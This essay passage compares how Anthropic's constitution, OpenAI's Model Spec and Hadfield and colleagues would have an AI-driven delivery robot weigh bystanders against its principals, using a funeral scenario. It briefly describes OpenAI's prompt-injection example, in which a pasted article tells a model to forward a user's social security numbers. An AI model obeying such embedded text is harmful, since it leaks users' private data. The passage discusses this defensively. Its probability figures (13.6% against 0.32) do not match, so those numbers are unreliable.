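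The constitution treats requests for more caution differently from requests for less, although the passage is about possible forgeries, not bystanders. Suppose the operator allows Claude to swear, but a message in the user's turn that claims to come from the operator tells it to stop. Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user had asked. If the message tried to unlock forbidden behaviour, Claude would need proof of its origin. By the same reasoning, a robot could honour a stranger's request to keep its distance but ignore a stranger's permission to come closer.

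This preference for caution has limits. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and they list needless refusals among the failures Claude should avoid. They also ask Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" (meaning authorised, not punished) who tell it to stop, but a passer-by does not normally have that authority.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a more explicit ranking. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and images have no authority unless somebody higher in the ranking delegates it to them. A camera's view of an angry pedestrian would presumably reach the model as an image or a tool output, so by default the model should not take orders from it. OpenAI's *Inside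 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the same basic ranking.

OpenAI wants models to consider the likely preferences of third parties, such as bystanders, when they interpret an instruction, and to favour methods that are easy to reverse and disturb non-users as little as possible. Its rule on side effects has root authority. The document has no general rule that a bystander's request for caution outweighs a request for boldness, but its provisions have a similar effect, because a bystander's distress can be a reason to choose a gentler method, while encouragement cannot widen what the user has authorised.

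Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to help enforce a community's rules, for example by refusing to do business with firms that flout the law. They argue that otherwise, as agents replace human trading partners, people would have less reason to obey. OpenAI forbids its models to adopt the enforcement of laws or morality as a goal of their own. A developer could still instruct an agent to avoid lawbreakers, so the two positions conflict mainly over agents that decide on their own to punish.

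### A mourner says go, a customer says come

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a chapel door during a funeral. A mourner waves it away, but its customer, who is inside, messages it to proceed. Neither company wrote its document for delivery robots, but if the robot runs on a model that follows one of them, the delivery company is the operator or developer and the customer is the user.

| Proposal | What the mourner's wave is | Mourner waves it away, customer says proceed | Mourner beckons it in, customer says wait |
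|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell | Evidence of what the group would punish | Look for a ruling; without one, weigh the evidence | The same, since approval is evidence too |
| Askell and colleagues | Information from someone whose interests count | Probably wait and tell the customer | Wait |
| OpenAI | Information without authority | Probably wait and ask the customer | Wait |

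The last two rows are inferences from general principles, because neither document discusses such a case.

Even if the wave is only evidence, it can change what the robot should do. Suppose the robot starts with the courtyard robot's numbers: a 20% probability that a rule forbids entering, and a threshold of 8% above which it should stay out. Suppose also that the customer, who is in the room and can see what is going on, is three times as likely to say "proceed" if there is no rule as she is if there is one. Her message alone would lower the probability to 7.7%, so the robot should go in. The wave raises it to 13.6%, even after the earlier allowance for people who hate robots, so the robot should wait.

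If the customer were in an office across the road, her message would be evidence that she was hungry but not evidence about the funeral. The robot should then leave its estimate at 0.32, the value it reached after the wave. A system that only compared ranks would treat the two cases alike, because she is the user in both.

The robot could usually avoid the conflict by telling the guest that someone had waved it away and asking her to come to the door. Both companies want their models to ask when an instruction is unclear. The documents are less helpful if she understands the situation and still insists. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's decisions within the user's "own life and purview", which might cover a widow's funeral arrangements but would not cover a guest's lunch at someone else's funeral. OpenAI requires side effects to be proportionate to the task but doesn't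 explain how to weigh disturbing the mourners against delivering a sandwich.

The delivery company could instruct its robots in advance to leave a ceremony whenever anyone present asks. Developers rank above users, so a mourner's request would then override the customer's instructions. But the mourner would have this power only because the company granted it, and the company could withdraw it.

### Where there is nobody to consult

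Most local norms, such as whether a group of friends accepts dark jokes, are not set by an institution in the ordinary sense. Hadfield can reply that conversation and shared habit are institutions too. But if a robot can learn their rulings only by watching who gets rebuked, it still has to interpret bystanders' reactions, and calling these practices institutions doesn't make that easier.

An institution could set defaults even for places whose customs it doesn't know. For example, a citizens' jury could decide that robots should leave a ceremony when someone asks, without knowing the family's customs. Funeral homes and mosques could publish their own exceptions. Robots would still not know many small customs, but they would avoid some of the mistakes that hurt people most.

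Even where an institution exists, it may not represent the people present. The members of the retailers' association in the essay are retailers, but the people they might treat unfairly are suppliers. A similar association of delivery companies would have little reason to include pedestrians. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell would leave matters of individual choice to voluntary bodies like the retailers' association. For other matters, a city or state could require agents to follow the law, and representative juries could rule on how it applies.

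The Skymeadow newcomer dealt with unrepresentative officials differently, by ignoring any chieftain whom the villagers ignored. This worked for apples, but it could go badly wrong on the street where most of the regulars jeer when a robot follows anti-discrimination law and serves customers of one ethnic group. A module that weighted institutions by how well they predict criticism would learn to disregard that law.

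The essay's theory allows for a remedy, because some institutions govern what others may decide. In the United States, the constitution lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly but does not let it abuse children. An agent could be designed to follow local custom only within such limits. The module that Sarkar and colleagues tested assigns each chieftain a weight but cannot represent one chieftain's authority over another.

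### Bystanders without standing

A ranking of principals has a different weakness in that bystanders can neither give orders nor appeal. The model should consider their interests, but it works for somebody else and decides for itself what those interests are. Li Gordon-Washington had nobody to complain to after a delivery robot bumped her from behind in Philadelphia. A model that gave her interests due weight might have prevented the collision, but it would not have provided a way to complain about one.

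The strongest reply is that anyone can be a bystander, including a thief. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. A model that obeyed everyone would send the numbers. If a robot treats a mourner's wave as evidence rather than an order, the mourner can still change what the robot does, and the customer is protected from instructions like the one in the article.

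That reply defends denying bystanders command, but it doesn't explain why the company alone should decide how much their interests weigh. OpenAI says it doesn't want to train its models to obey or refuse orders based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be making very broad moral judgments. But someone at the company still has to write the default rules. Any employee can propose changes to the *Model Spec*, and the public can comment, but a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.

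Hadfield has a related objection to AI constitutions. Phrases such as "due process" are worded generally to last, so people need courts with settled procedures to decide what they mean in a particular case. OpenAI accepts much of this. It compares its document to a written constitution, which also needs clarifications and explicit rulings, and it publishes worked examples to guide interpretation. Hadfield and OpenAI still disagree about who should make the rulings.

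The two approaches could also work together. OpenAI's root rules, which customers cannot override, are meant to stop models from breaking the law. If a city gave people at a ceremony the legal right to send robots away, a robot would have to leave when a mourner waved it off, even if its customer told it to stay. Carolyn Marvin could also argue to the city council that robots should not replace couriers at all, and the council would have the power to act if she persuaded its members.
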